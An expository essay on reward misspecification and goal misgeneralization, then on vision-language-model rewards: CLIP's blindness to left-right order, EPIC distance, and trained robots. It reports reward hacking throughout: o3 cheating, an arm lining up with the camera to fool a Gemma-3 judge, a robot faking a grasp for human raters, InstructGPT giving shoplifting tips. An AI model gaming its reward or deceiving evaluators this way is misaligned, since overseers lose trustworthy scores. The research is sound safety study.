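Any one of these tests can be used consistently, but mixing them can put a failure in neither category or in both. Suppose an agent trains in a grid world without lava, under a reward that would give 100 points for stepping into lava, and walks into some after deployment. If researchers judge the reward by its training feedback and the agent by its reward after deployment, the failure belongs to neither category, because the feedback was correct and the agent scored very well. If they instead judge the reward by what it gives after deployment and the agent by the training feedback, the failure belongs to both.

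### Was wrong behaviour ever rewarded?

For rewards that depend only on visible behaviour, including any score for a camera image, Steven Byrnes favours asking whether the agent was ever rewarded for doing the wrong thing during training. If it was, the failure is outer, and if it did the right thing for the wrong reasons, the failure is inner. By this test, a blind spot that the agent exploited during training is an outer failure. An untested blind spot is an inner failure, as are both quiz scenarios.

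Whether a reward erred during training is a clear question, but outsiders often can't answer it. In *steve2152's shortform*, a collection of brief forum notes, Byrnes writes that the tendency of OpenAI's model o3 to lie and cheat is reward hacking if o3 got some training questions right by cheating, but that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did. It is a separate hypothesis that o3 would not cheat now if training had offered no chance to cheat successfully.

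Byrnes's longer treatment, *The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026), defines inner alignment in terms of the agent's value function, its learned estimate of how good a plan is. An agent is inner aligned if this estimate matches the reward the plan would actually bring. Byrnes points out that many value functions fit the same history of rewards. For example, a penalty for lying and a penalty for getting caught lying may be indistinguishable in training.

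Under this definition, a World B agent that has learned to value only red on blue is inner misaligned, although it wants exactly what the designers want. Its value function is inaccurate because it underestimates the reverse stack, which would also earn 1 from the blind reward. Teaching the agent the true score would improve its inner alignment but make its behaviour worse. Byrnes describes the same problem with an agent that correctly predicts a huge reward for hacking its own reward system, and he concludes that the designers should oppose such an update regardless of its effect on inner alignment. Ngo's scheme avoids this problem by counting a failure only if the behaviour is undesirable.

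### The word "misgeneralization"

In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, Nate Soares (2023) objects to the term "misgeneralization" because it covers two different problems. In one, an AI has learned to care about "making people happy", but its concept of happiness eventually leads it to lock people in cells and fill them with opiates. In the other, the AI never cared about happiness. It had other goals, such as desires for energy and memory, that together happened to produce kindness in training but no longer do once the AI is more capable. Soares compares this second problem to primates inventing condoms. Primates were never pursuing genetic fitness, so they did not wrongly extend a concept of it.

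He thinks that Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, conflate the two problems. They define goal misgeneralization as competently advancing an unintended high-level goal in a new setting, and this definition doesn't mention how the agent acquired that goal.

In the discussion below the essay, Byrnes defends the word "misgeneralization". As he uses it, an agent that gets rewards in some situations and acts in others has generalized by definition, and "mis" means only that the programmer considers the result wrong. Another commenter proposes "malgeneralization", to avoid suggesting that there was one natural way to generalize correctly. This suggestion has some merit for World B. An arm that stacks whatever moves need not have a distorted concept of red on blue, and the training data gave it no reason to prefer the designers' goal.

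One author of Langosco and colleagues' definition would call the opiate case misspecification, since the AI is still doing well by its training objective. But he concedes that extending a reward function beyond the training distribution is generally "sketchy", and says every definition he knows of has flaws of similar size.

### A reward that nobody gave

His concession points to the best argument against judging a reward by all possible inputs. A value that the reward function never gave cannot have influenced the agent, so the blind and the perfect reward train the same arm in World B. The score for a reverse stack cannot explain the arm's behaviour, because it played no part in the arm's training.

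This is correct about causes. The screw and the agent's inductive bias explain why the World B agent builds the wrong stack, without any reference to the unused score. But people also ask whether a reward is fit for use, and the unused score affects the answer once the use changes.

The most obvious change is further training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues look for distinguishing situations and train the agent on them, which works only if the reward favours the true goal there. For cases where it may not, they suggest that future methods could treat the true goal as uncertain. Ngo expects highly capable agents to keep learning during deployment, in which case no clear line separates rewards that affect training from those that don't. In Shah and colleagues' simulated forest, an agent learned continuously from rewards for chopping trees. It got good at chopping before it learned to chop sustainably,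 and cut down nearly everything. The reward eventually corrected this behaviour, because the yield collapsed and a few trees grew back, but a reward with a blind spot there would never have done so.

Engineers may also reuse the reward. If they move the arm to a table without a screw and train it again, the score for the reverse stack, which had no effect before, will determine what the arm learns.

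Finally, they may use the reward to test the agent. Suppose the World B agent meets 100 new scenes with loose blocks and builds the reverse stack in 60 of them. A perfect reward would count 40 successes, but the blind one would count all 100. The fault had no effect in training, but now it hides the failures from the people checking for them. This may be the most worrying of the three uses, because a team that trusts a VLM to score training is likely to trust it to score the evaluation too.

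### InstructGPT and the instructions to labellers

The same uncertainty arises with InstructGPT, a real language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. But when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice, including switching bar codes and bribing an employee. Shah and colleagues speculate that its tuning contained few harmful questions. If so, the goal "provide an informative answer" would have fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did, and the failure would be goal misgeneralization.

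The labellers who compared InstructGPT's answers during training were told to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so they might have preferred the shoplifting tips to a polite refusal. If they did, the feedback process favoured the wrong answer and the failure is misspecification. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the rewards for such answers were noisy, with some labellers preferring the harmful answer and others rejecting it. Shah and colleagues leave the classification open, while Ngo and colleagues cite the example as conjectured goal misgeneralization.

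The model's answer is the same whether the failure is misspecification or goal misgeneralization, so reading it can't show which occurred. It would help to have a record of which questions the labellers saw, what they had been told to prefer, and how they scored refusals. If they saw no harmful questions, a test based on actual feedback would classify the failure as goal misgeneralization whatever the instructions were, while the result of a test based on hypothetical feedback would still depend on the instructions.

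Overviews of AI safety also differ on what separates misspecification from misgeneralization. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes specification gaming to an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralization to an underspecified one, meaning one that several goals fit. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) instead treats underspecification as a common cause of goal misspecification, and attributes misgeneralization to limited training data. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, misspecification means that the goal given to the model is an imperfect proxy, and misgeneralization means that the model draws incorrect general lessons from its training data. By those definitions, an untested blind spot can easily involve both.

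### What the engineers should change

*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* proposes that designers settle whether such a reward is misspecified by deciding in advance what the reward is responsible for and what the training process is responsible for. Few people would expect the reward for a narrow question-answering system to penalize kidnapping, but they might expect it for a general AI that can act in the world. In an interview quoted in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Paul Christiano doubts that one can look at a system and sort its parts into outer and inner. He uses the words mostly for a strategy that starts by developing an objective that captures what people want.

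Shah reaches a similar view and prefers to talk about the quality of the feedback and the range of the training data, since engineers can change both. Whichever label we use, both worlds need a corrected reward, and World B also needs either scenes with loose blocks or a learner with a different inductive bias. Engineers should correct the reward before adding the scenes, because adding them with the faulty reward would turn World B into World A.

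## Left and right in contrastive encoders

The reward in World A and World B was invented, and it gave both stacks exactly the same score. Real contrastive encoders give nearly the same score to some scenes that differ, most clearly when the difference is which of two objects is on the left.

### Captions as bags of words

*When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave like Bags-of-Words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) provided early evidence with ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), a benchmark built from annotated photographs. A typical case pairs a picture with two captions made of the same words, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". A model passes if it scores the correct caption higher, so guessing gives 50%. ARO has 23,937 such cases about relations and 28,748 about attributes, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" against "the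 open cat and the crouched door".

CLIP passed 63% of the relation tests and 62% of the attribute tests. BLIP, another vision-language model, reached 88% on attributes but assigned a probability of 81% to a caption in which the grass eats the horse. The models' scores resembled those of a bag of words, a representation that records which words occur but not their order.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues blamed the training task. CLIP learns by matching each picture in a batch to its own caption, and a batch rarely contains two captions with the same words in a different order, so a model can do well without using word order. When they shuffled all the words in the captions of a standard dataset, CLIP still ranked the right caption first for 34% of pictures, compared with 50% when the words were in order.

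As a remedy, they trained CLIP further with swapped captions as wrong answers, which raised its relation score from 63% to 81%. But accuracy on "to the left of" and "to the right of" only rose from 49% to 50%. These two relations make up almost two thirds of the relation cases, yet the overall score hardly reflects the failure because it weights all 48 relations equally, and most have far fewer cases.

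### A photograph and its mirror image

When a score is near 50%, the encoder may have lost the difference between left and right, or the picture's vector may contain the difference but comparing it with the caption's vector does not reveal it. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou distinguished between these possibilities in ten encoders, including several versions of CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2.

Their main test set has 206 photographs, two for each of 103 pairs of objects, with one object to the left of the other in the first photograph and to the right in the second. Each encoder scores both photographs against a single caption, much as a VLM reward scores two outcomes. Averaged over the ten encoders, the correct photograph scored higher 50.2% of the time.

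In a second test, each photograph competes with its own mirror image. Let $z(I)$ be the vector of picture $I$, scaled to length one, and $z(FI)$ the vector of its mirror image. The first can be split into two parts:

$$z^{+} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(I) + z(FI)\big) \qquad\qquad z^{-} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(I) - z(FI)\big)$$

Mirroring the picture leaves $z^{+}$ unchanged and flips the sign of $z^{-}$. For any caption vector $t$, it follows that

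$$z(I)\cdot t - z(FI)\cdot t = 2\, z^{-}\cdot t$$

A reward based on this score can therefore separate a scene from its mirror image only through $z^{-}$, which can be very short. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou mention a length of about 0.05, at which the two pictures' scores would differ by only 0.1 even for a caption pointing straight along $z^{-}$.

To test whether $z^{-}$ contains the arrangement, they kept the encoder fixed and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. On pairs of objects it had not trained on, the probe told left from right with 77% to 99% accuracy, depending on the encoder. With the whole vector instead of $z^{-}$, accuracy was 65% to 94%. The vectors therefore contained the left-right information even though their caption scores were at chance.

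The mirror test needs a control, because an encoder can favour a picture over its mirror image for reasons unrelated to the caption. One SigLIP 2 model scored the original photograph higher in only 35% of cases, with both the correct caption and the opposite one, which suggests a bias towards the mirror images rather than a reversed understanding of left and right. Once Mostajabdaveh and Zhou removed such effects, all ten encoders scored between 47% and 51%, indistinguishable from guessing. In a reward, a bias like this might push an agent towards the same arrangement whether the task sentence contained "left" or "right".

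### Information that captions cannot reach

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou call this an access failure. Pictures of the two arrangements separate along a direction in the embedding space. For every encoder, that direction is nearly perpendicular (within five degrees) to the difference between the vectors of a "left" caption and the matching "right" caption. The two caption vectors are also nearly the same, with a cosine of at least 0.97.

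A formula predicts how often a caption will rank two pictures correctly:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\left(\frac{m}{2\sigma}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the gap between the average "left" picture and the average "right" picture, and $\sigma$ is the spread of the pictures around those averages, both measured along the direction that the captions use for scoring. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Anything else that varies along the scoring direction, such as lighting or the kind of object, increases $\sigma$. If that direction is at right angles to the line between the two averages, $m$ is zero and the formula gives $\Phi(0)$, or 50%. The predictions differed from the measured left-right accuracies by 1.6 percentage points on average. With the best possible scoring direction, the same formula gives 93.5%.

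Bad caption wording does not seem to explain why most encoders scored near chance. The best of 22 ordinary phrasings scored between 48% and 56%, depending on the encoder. The researchers then searched a million captions built from templates, choosing the best on half of the object pairs and testing it on the other half. Nine of the ten encoders stayed near chance, with medians between 49% and 56%.

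The exception was ConvNeXt-CLIP, for which the search found captions with a median accuracy of 67.8%. One of them begins "somewhat a picture of the the blanket lies on the left-hand side", which no designer would write. The encoder's vectors also carry an unusually strong left-right signal, so even a slightly better aligned caption can use it. No finite search can prove that the other nine encoders lack such a caption, but anyone writing task sentences by hand is unlikely to find one.

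The same gap exists for attribute binding, which means linking each attribute to the right object. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested CLIP on artificial scenes with two objects. When they swapped the attributes in a caption, for example changing "red cube and blue sphere" to "blue cube and red sphere", CLIP chose the correct caption over the swapped one in 50% to 58% of cases. But linear probes on the picture vectors identified a given object's attribute with 95% to 99% accuracy, even for combinations missing from the probes' training data.

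Koishigarina and colleagues then left both encoders unchanged and multiplied every caption vector by one learned matrix before the comparison. Accuracy rose to between 94% and 97%. Both encoders had already represented the binding, but in directions that did not match. This is encouraging for a reward that confuses colours, because training one matrix takes little compute. The matrix helped with spatial relations only when its training data included them.

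### Information lost in pooling

In other pictures, the arrangement is missing from the vector itself. An image encoder computes a grid of vectors, one for each patch of the picture, and pools them into the single vector that it compares with the caption. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou pasted two cut-out objects onto a plain background and moved them around each other in steps of 90 degrees, keeping both upright, so the four pictures in each set differed only in the arrangement.

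A probe on the pooled vector distinguished almost perfectly between objects that were side by side and objects that were one above the other. But it identified which object was on which side only 46% to 59% of the time, and more flexible classifiers also stayed near chance on nine of the ten encoders. The patch grid still contained this information, since a simple calculation on the patches identified the correct one of the four arrangements in 81% to 99% of cases.

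This is a pooling failure. Neither a better caption nor a learned matrix on the text side can fix it, because the picture vector no longer contains the left-right information. In the earlier formula for ties, an access failure leaves a difference between the two picture vectors that is at right angles to the sentence vector, while a pooling failure removes that difference before the comparison.

Robot cameras often record cluttered rooms, and for such scenes the evidence suggests that pooling loses left-right information. Probes on the pooled vector scored between 48% and 53% on 1,224 everyday left-right examples. The patch calculation reached 72% to 75% on a subset with common pairs of objects.

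That calculation could replace the faulty part of a reward. Let $x_j$ be the horizontal position of patch $j$, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and $p_j$ its vector. To check whether object $A$ is to the left of object $B$, compute

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} x_j \; p_j \cdot \big(t(B) - t(A)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of patches and $t(A)$ and $t(B)$ are the vectors of the objects' names. The score is high when the patches that match $B$ lie further right than those that match $A$. The calculation requires no training. On an index of 118,287 photographs, adding a version of it to the ordinary score raised left-right accuracy from 51–53% to 81–96%. It does need a task sentence already split into two objects and a relation, and it works less well if an object appears more than once.

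Training on more relational captions did not help. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained 24 models from scratch on natural photographs, in some cases with a true spatial relation in every caption, and the models averaged 50.0% accuracy on left-right. Three attempts to fine-tune an existing CLIP model produced accuracies between 48.5% and 51.5%.

### A proof that no embedding can do it all

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that if a CLIP-like embedding space represents basic content correctly, it cannot also represent attribute binding, spatial relations or negation correctly. On this view, the problem comes from the space itself rather than from how the model is trained.

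Their proof starts with a picture of two objects, $x$ and $y$. Its vector $v$ should be close to the vectors of both objects and far from those of all the others, so they choose the unit vector that maximises

$$v \cdot \Big( i(x) + i(y) - \sum_{z \neq x,y} i(z) \Big)$$

where $i(x)$ is the vector of a picture of $x$ alone. They assume that the vectors of all the objects add up to about zero. The absent objects then sum to roughly $-(i(x)+i(y))$, and the best $v$ points along $i(x) + i(y)$. This is the superposition step, which makes the picture of two objects a rescaled sum of the pictures of each.

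Next they add attributes, such as red ($a$) and blue ($b$). They assume that making an object red shifts its vector along the text vector for "red", and by the same amount for both objects. So a red $x$ has the vector $(1-\delta)\,i(x) + p\,t(a)$, with $\delta$ small, and a blue $y$ has $(1-\delta)\,i(y) + q\,t(b)$. Their sum is

$$(1-\delta)\big(i(x)+i(y)\big) + p\,t(a) + q\,t(b)$$

A blue $x$ and a red $y$ give the same sum as a red $x$ and a blue $y$, so a red cube and blue sphere map to the same point in the space as a blue cube and red sphere.

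The argument about space is different, and it does not merge left with right. It compares three pictures of the same objects. The first has the objects in the same places in the frame as the second, and in the same relation to each other as the third. The first picture should therefore be more similar to both than to an unrelated arrangement of the objects. In the derivation, however, increasing one of these two similarities decreases the other by the same amount. For negation, the derivation places "not a dog" directly opposite "dog". "Not a dog" and "not a cat" are then only as similar as "dog" and "cat", but Kang and colleagues require them to be more similar, since both are true of most other things.

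The weakest point is the choice of a best vector. Basic content requires only that present objects score higher than absent ones, and many vectors satisfy this. Suppose a tiny vector $w$ is added to the vector for the picture of the red cube and blue sphere, and subtracted from the vector for the picture with the colours swapped. If $w$ is small enough, present objects still score higher than absent ones, but the two pictures no longer have the same vector. The assumption about attributes is also doubtful, and Kang and colleagues call it strong. They show that adding random noise hardly changes the result, but a systematic difference between a red cube and a red sphere would not be random noise.

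Real CLIP vectors fit the superposition step fairly well but not the conclusion about colours. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* that sums of object vectors explain 75% to 84% of the variation among CLIP's vectors for artificial scenes. But the vector for a red cube is more than "red" plus "cube", so the sum of object vectors still shows which colour belongs to which shape.

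Multiplication is one way to achieve this. Suppose one coordinate of each object's vector is a number for its colour, $r$ or $b$, times a number for its shape, $c$ or $s$. Then the red cube and blue sphere sum to $rc + bs$, and the blue cube and red sphere sum to $bc + rs$. The difference is $(r-b)(c-s)$, which is zero only if the two colours or the two shapes have the same number. Uselis and colleagues trained small models from scratch. These models learned interactions of this kind and, given enough combinations in training, correctly matched combinations they had never seen. In CLIP, the rule for building an object's vector is far more complicated and changes from one combination to the next, which probably explains why its two encoders don't learn the same rule.

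### Small models that learn left and right

Small models can also learn spatial relations. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) trained pairs of encoders on pictures made of a single row of ten pixels. Each object filled one pixel, and captions had the form "3 is on the left of 7", with numbers standing for kinds of object. A typical run had 20 kinds, of which 15 appeared in pairs during training and the other five appeared only alone.

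When training included enough kinds of object, the models also matched pictures and captions for pairs of the held-out kinds. The variety of objects mattered much more than the variety of positions. In a version with four-by-four-pixel pictures, accuracy on new pairs reached 98%.

Yamamoto and colleagues also found how the models told left from right. A transformer's attention weights set how much each position contributes to the output. In some parts of the image encoder, these weights rose steadily from left to right, so the object on the right contributed more, whatever it was. Removing the effect of position from the weights reduced left-right accuracy to about 50%, although the models still recognised which objects were present.

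This result counts against the broad claim that one space cannot represent both content and spatial relations, because the small models learned both to recognise single objects and to order pairs. It does not contradict the spatial part of the impossibility proof, which requires captions about places in the frame as well as captions about relations. The small models had only captions about relations.

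The conflict with the 24 models trained on natural photographs is harder to explain. One difference is how often the training task makes order matter. With 15 kinds of object and ten pictures for each ordered pair, the small models had about 2,200 training pictures in batches of 50. A picture of 3 to the left of 7 would therefore share a batch with one of 7 to the left of 3 about one time in five, and training went through the data 10,000 times. Reversed pairs are much rarer in ordinary photographs. But Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also trained models with the exact left-right counterpart of each example in the same batch, and these scored only 47% to 53%. Frequency therefore can't be the whole explanation, and nobody has yet shown what is missing. The small models also failed with a one-layer text encoder when the captions used both "left" and "right", and needed a second layer.

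### Rewording the task

Rewording the sentence is unlikely to fix a reward that confuses left with right, though a designer will probably try that first. Rewording changes $t$, but with an access failure almost every $t$ is orthogonal to the difference between the image embeddings, and with a pooling failure those embeddings are nearly the same.

Rewording does change the scores, which may mislead the designer. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, ran 190 search queries over roughly a million video frames. Synonyms and paraphrases changed the rankings greatly, and even a full stop at the end of a query had some effect. Shuffling keywords changed the rankings less than dropping the other words from the query. So a reworded sentence may well produce a noticeably different reward that is still blind to the arrangement.

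Testing many phrasings on a few pictures also risks selecting one that succeeded by chance. Suppose a designer tests 22 phrasings on four pairs of photographs, and each phrasing is no more accurate than a coin flip. Each has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four pairs right. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 76%, and the designer will probably keep that one.

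Comparing the task sentence with its opposite doesn't solve the problem either. Baumli and colleagues turn the scores of several sentences into probabilities and reward the agent when the task sentence's probability is above a threshold. If the alternatives include the same sentence with "right" in place of "left", the two will have similar scores for every picture, and any gap between them will have little to do with the arrangement. If the scores are equal, the task sentence's probability can't exceed one half, so the agent is never rewarded if the threshold is higher than that and can be rewarded for either arrangement if it is lower.

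### What the agent can see

An agent can learn to act on differences that the reward does not capture. In most of these experiments the patch grid still contained the arrangement, and in the simple photographs the pooled vector did too. The arrangement is also visible in the pixels. An agent that learns from camera images has its own network, which works more like a trained probe than like a caption, so it can learn to use the arrangement. The arm in World B, for example, could learn to put red on blue from a reward that does not distinguish the two orders, if its inductive bias happened to favour that goal.

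Suppose a robot has to put a cup to the left of a plate, but both sides earn the same reward. The agent may still settle on one side, as agents tend to do when outcomes are tied. A person who sees the cup land on the left every time might conclude that the reward distinguishes left from right. They can check this by scoring pictures of both arrangements with the VLM, because the agent's behaviour doesn't show whether the rewards differ. If the policy receives only the pooled CLIP vector, though, it can also fail to distinguish the arrangements in scenes where pooling has removed that information.

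## A humanoid and a robot arm rewarded from camera images

Scoring a few pictures can reveal a tie, but researchers have to train an agent to see how the tie affects its behavior. They have done this with a simulated humanoid and a simulated robot arm. In both cases, as in World A, the agent could reach the confusable alternative during training.

### Eight poses from eight sentences

Rocamonde and colleagues ran the humanoid experiments in 2023 with the largest publicly available CLIP model at the time, so the results are a poor guide to what encoders can do today. For each task, they trained the robot for 10 million steps, using only the CLIP score for a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" as the reward. Before training, they gave the scene more realistic colours and fixed the camera in place, because the simulator's usual camera moves with the body and can make some poses impossible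 to judge. The success rate for kneeling was 36% with the original colours and camera, 91% with the new colours, and 100% with both changes.

Nobody had a formula for correct kneeling, so a person had to judge the results. For each task, the researchers ran training four times and picked the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward. One of them watched 100 episodes of 100 steps each and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it.

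| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |

The CLIP reward was used both to train the policies and to select which ones to test, so the human rater was the only check that did not share the reward's blind spots.

Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that CLIP can't tell a robot with crossed arms, or with its hands on its hips, from one that is simply standing, because the poses look too similar. If so, plain standing is a confusable alternative that is easy to reach, since the robot had no trouble learning to stand. They explain the one-leg task differently. The humanoid has round feet, so balancing on one may be very hard or even impossible in the simulator, in which case a perfect reward would not have helped.

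A success rate of 0% would fit either explanation. It would also fit a third, in which CLIP scores crossed arms highest but gives about the same score to every arm position along the way. The policy with the highest reward would then be the intended one, but the scores wouldn't guide the agent toward it.

Lindner and colleagues mention that the robot could briefly perform both of the failed poses. This counts somewhat against the third explanation for crossed arms. If the robot crossed its arms during training and scored clearly higher when it did, the algorithm should have trained it to keep them crossed. But it may have lost its balance with its arms crossed. The brief successes on the one-leg task show little, because getting onto a round foot for a moment is much easier than staying there for fifty steps.

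The rater's criteria may indicate what the robot did instead. They exclude hands that touch without crossing from "crossed arms", and hands on the chest from "hands on hips". People often add such exclusions after seeing near misses. If that happened here, the reward did influence the arms, and the pose that CLIP failed to distinguish from crossed arms was closer to crossed arms than plain standing is.

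The 64% for hands on hips is hard to explain with an exact tie. With only one policy, we can't tell whether CLIP scored the right pose slightly higher or the chosen run happened to settle on it, as agents can when outcomes are tied.

Rocamonde and colleagues also tried to sharpen the reward with a second, neutral sentence, "a humanoid robot". Let $g$ be the vector of the task sentence, $b$ the vector of the neutral one and $s$ the vector of the picture, all of length one. The adjusted reward is

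$$R(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\| \alpha\, \mathrm{proj}_L\, s + (1-\alpha)\, s - g \big\|^2$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_L\, s$ is the point closest to $s$ on the line through $b$ and $g$. With $\alpha = 0$ this is the ordinary cosine. With $\alpha = 1$, only the picture's position along the line from "a humanoid robot" to the task sentence counts.

On the three poses the robot had failed to master, a small $\alpha$ made little difference and larger values made the results worse. An encoder with an access failure, such as one that confuses left with right, would give this result. If pictures of crossed and uncrossed arms differ only in directions perpendicular to the line, the projection removes the difference entirely. But the result would also be unsurprising if the robot's body caused the failures.

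A direct test would be to pose the humanoid by hand in the simulator, with its arms crossed, uncrossed or merely touching, and compare the scores. Cachet, Dance and Sigaud (2024), in *Bridging Environments and Language with Rendering Functions and Vision-Language Models*, built a system that similarly separates scoring errors from policy errors. It first searches for a pose whose images score highly for the sentence, and then a separately trained policy tries to reach that pose. The scoring is at fault if the search returns the wrong pose, and the policy is at fault if the robot never reaches a correct one. On 205 of 256 tasks, this system did better than comparable multi-task agents trained with VLM scores as rewards. It can't handle tasks without a final pose, such as juggling.

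### Larger encoders

Rocamonde and colleagues repeated the kneeling training with four encoders of different sizes. The success rate was 0% with the three smaller encoders and 100% with the largest, over two runs each. Yet their measure of reward quality, EPIC distance, improved smoothly with size, and they say it would have been difficult to predict at what size training would start to succeed.

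One would expect a sudden change in behaviour if the smaller encoders gave kneeling and some easier pose nearly the same reward. As in the block example, a reward can improve steadily for a long time before the best policy changes. But the smaller encoders' rewards may instead have been too noisy to learn from.

Lindner and colleagues provide some evidence for ties. In preliminary experiments with smaller CLIP models, they saw what looked like reward hacking, where an agent raises its reward without doing the task. This behaviour disappeared with larger models, and the researchers were somewhat surprised to find so little of it overall.

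Baumli and colleagues found a similar trend in a simulated house, using encoders with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Larger encoders were more accurate on recorded episodes and produced better agents. The VLM reward and the true reward differed systematically, but they rose together throughout training. With longer training, an agent might still have learned to raise the VLM reward without raising the true one.

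### A quality score that depends on its sample

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed EPIC distance to compare two rewards without training an agent on either. The calculation first removes any bonuses that cancel out over a whole trajectory, since these do not affect which policy is best. It then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a chosen sample of transitions:

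$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

A distance of 0 means the two rewards agree perfectly on the sample, up to scale, and 1 means they are exactly opposed.

In the humanoid study, the true reward was a person's label for each picture, 1 if it showed the goal and 0 if it did not. The correlation then has a simple form:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_{\text{label}}}{\sigma_{\text{CLIP}}}\,\big(\bar R_{\text{goal}} - \bar R_{\text{other}}\big)$$

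Here $\bar R_{\text{goal}}$ and $\bar R_{\text{other}}$ are the average CLIP scores of pictures that do and do not show the goal, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. Every quantity in the formula is calculated from the sample, so the result depends on which pictures the sample includes.

Suppose a sample has 1,000 pictures, 200 of which show crossed arms. Suppose also that the reward is 1 for pictures of crossed arms or of hands that merely touch, and 0 for all others.

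| Pictures of touching hands among the 1,000 | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.76 | 0.34 |

The reward is the same in every row. An agent trained on it could spend all its time with its hands touching, even though the reward gets a perfect score in the first row.

Gleave and colleagues make the same point with Mirage, a reward they built to defeat their own measure of the distance between rewards. The agent has to move around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near a false goal on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the real one. On a sample of random movements, which rarely reach the false goal, the distance between Mirage and the true reward was only 0.017. On a sample from an expert who went straight to the real goal, it was 0.00005. Yet agents trained on Mirage averaged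 a true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward. A sample that mixed random and expert behaviour exposed the fault, with a distance of 0.397.

They also prove a guarantee, which fails in the same circumstances. If an agent follows the best policy for reward $R_B$ when the true reward is $R_A$, it loses at most

$$16\,K\,\|R_A\|_2\,\frac{D}{1-\gamma}$$

$\|R_A\|_2$ measures the size of the true reward, and $K$ measures how well the sample covers the transitions that the two best policies make. For every transition, $K$ times its probability in the sample must be at least as large as its probability under either policy. If one of the policies ends in a state that the sample lacks, no finite $K$ is large enough and the guarantee doesn't apply.

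Rocamonde and colleagues took their humanoid images from policies saved during the most successful run with the largest CLIP model, so the sample shows what that robot did as it learned. A smaller encoder might overrate a strange crouch that this robot never tried, and the EPIC distance would not reflect the error. This could partly explain why the distance improved so smoothly while the success rate jumped.

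*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) reports that EPIC's estimates also become unstable when the sample contains only a small part of the possible transitions, as in an example where about 77% are missing. The instability comes from the step that removes cancelling bonuses. For a reward that depends only on the state reached, this step only subtracts a constant, so this problem should not affect the humanoid results.

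EPIC does have an advantage over watching trained agents, because its sample can include transitions that are impossible in training. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards for a small grid that favour the same route when every move goes as planned. If the floor is slippery, the best routes differ, because one of the rewards has a steep penalty for falling off a cliff. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, although agents trained on the dry floor would behave identically. Similarly, the engineers in World B could discover an untested blind spot by adding a picture of the reverse stack to their sample, but only if they thought of the reverse stack.

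### An arm that lined up with the camera

Three Stanford students found a much clearer case of exploitation in a 2025 course project. They used the standard simulated Fetch robot, whose arm has to move its gripper to a red sphere. The judge was Gemma-3, a generative model with 27 billion parameters, which generated a text score from an image of the scene.

The students tested the scores before training. When the gripper and the sphere lay in a plane parallel to the picture, the score rose as the gripper got closer, with a correlation of 0.6. When one was behind the other as seen from the camera, the correlation was −0.2, so the score was almost useless as a guide to distance. For random positions, the correlation was 0.1.

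They then trained an agent on these scores and tested it on 100 random targets. More than 80% of the final gripper positions fell in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight through the target. The camera looked across the table at 45 degrees, and the gripper's errors in the two horizontal directions had a correlation of 0.90, as expected if the arm kept to a diagonal line. The gripper came within the required 0.05 units of the sphere in only 7% of episodes, despite high scores from Gemma-3. In the camera image, a gripper well in front of or behind the sphere looked about as good as one touching it.

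The prompt in the project's appendix may explain part of this. The judge is instructed to estimate the distance in pixels between the gripper and the sphere, which is zero whenever the two are on the same line of sight from the camera. It is also instructed to assume that a sphere it can't see is behind the gripper, and that the gripper is therefore probably close. Even a judge with perfect depth perception would have given the same reward to many wrong positions if it followed these instructions. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what agents do when positions at different depths get the same reward than about how well Gemma-3 perceives depth.

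Human judges have made the same mistake. OpenAI's 2017 post on training agents from people's judgements, *Learning from human preferences*, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

The Stanford result comes from a student report on one environment. Each training run took about 35 hours, so the students could do only a few. The report gives the success rate as 7% in one place and 0% in another. The clustering along the line of sight is more convincing than either figure, because the students had predicted it from the untrained scores and it is hard to see what else would produce it.

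### Why a second camera breaks the tie

Suppose the camera is at point $c$ and the target at point $g$. Every point of the form

$$x = c + \lambda\,(g - c), \qquad \lambda > 0$$

appears at the same place in the picture as the target. If the reward depends only on distance in the picture, it is the same all along this line. A second camera to one side has its own line of sight through the target, and the two lines cross only at the target itself. No other point can look right from both cameras.

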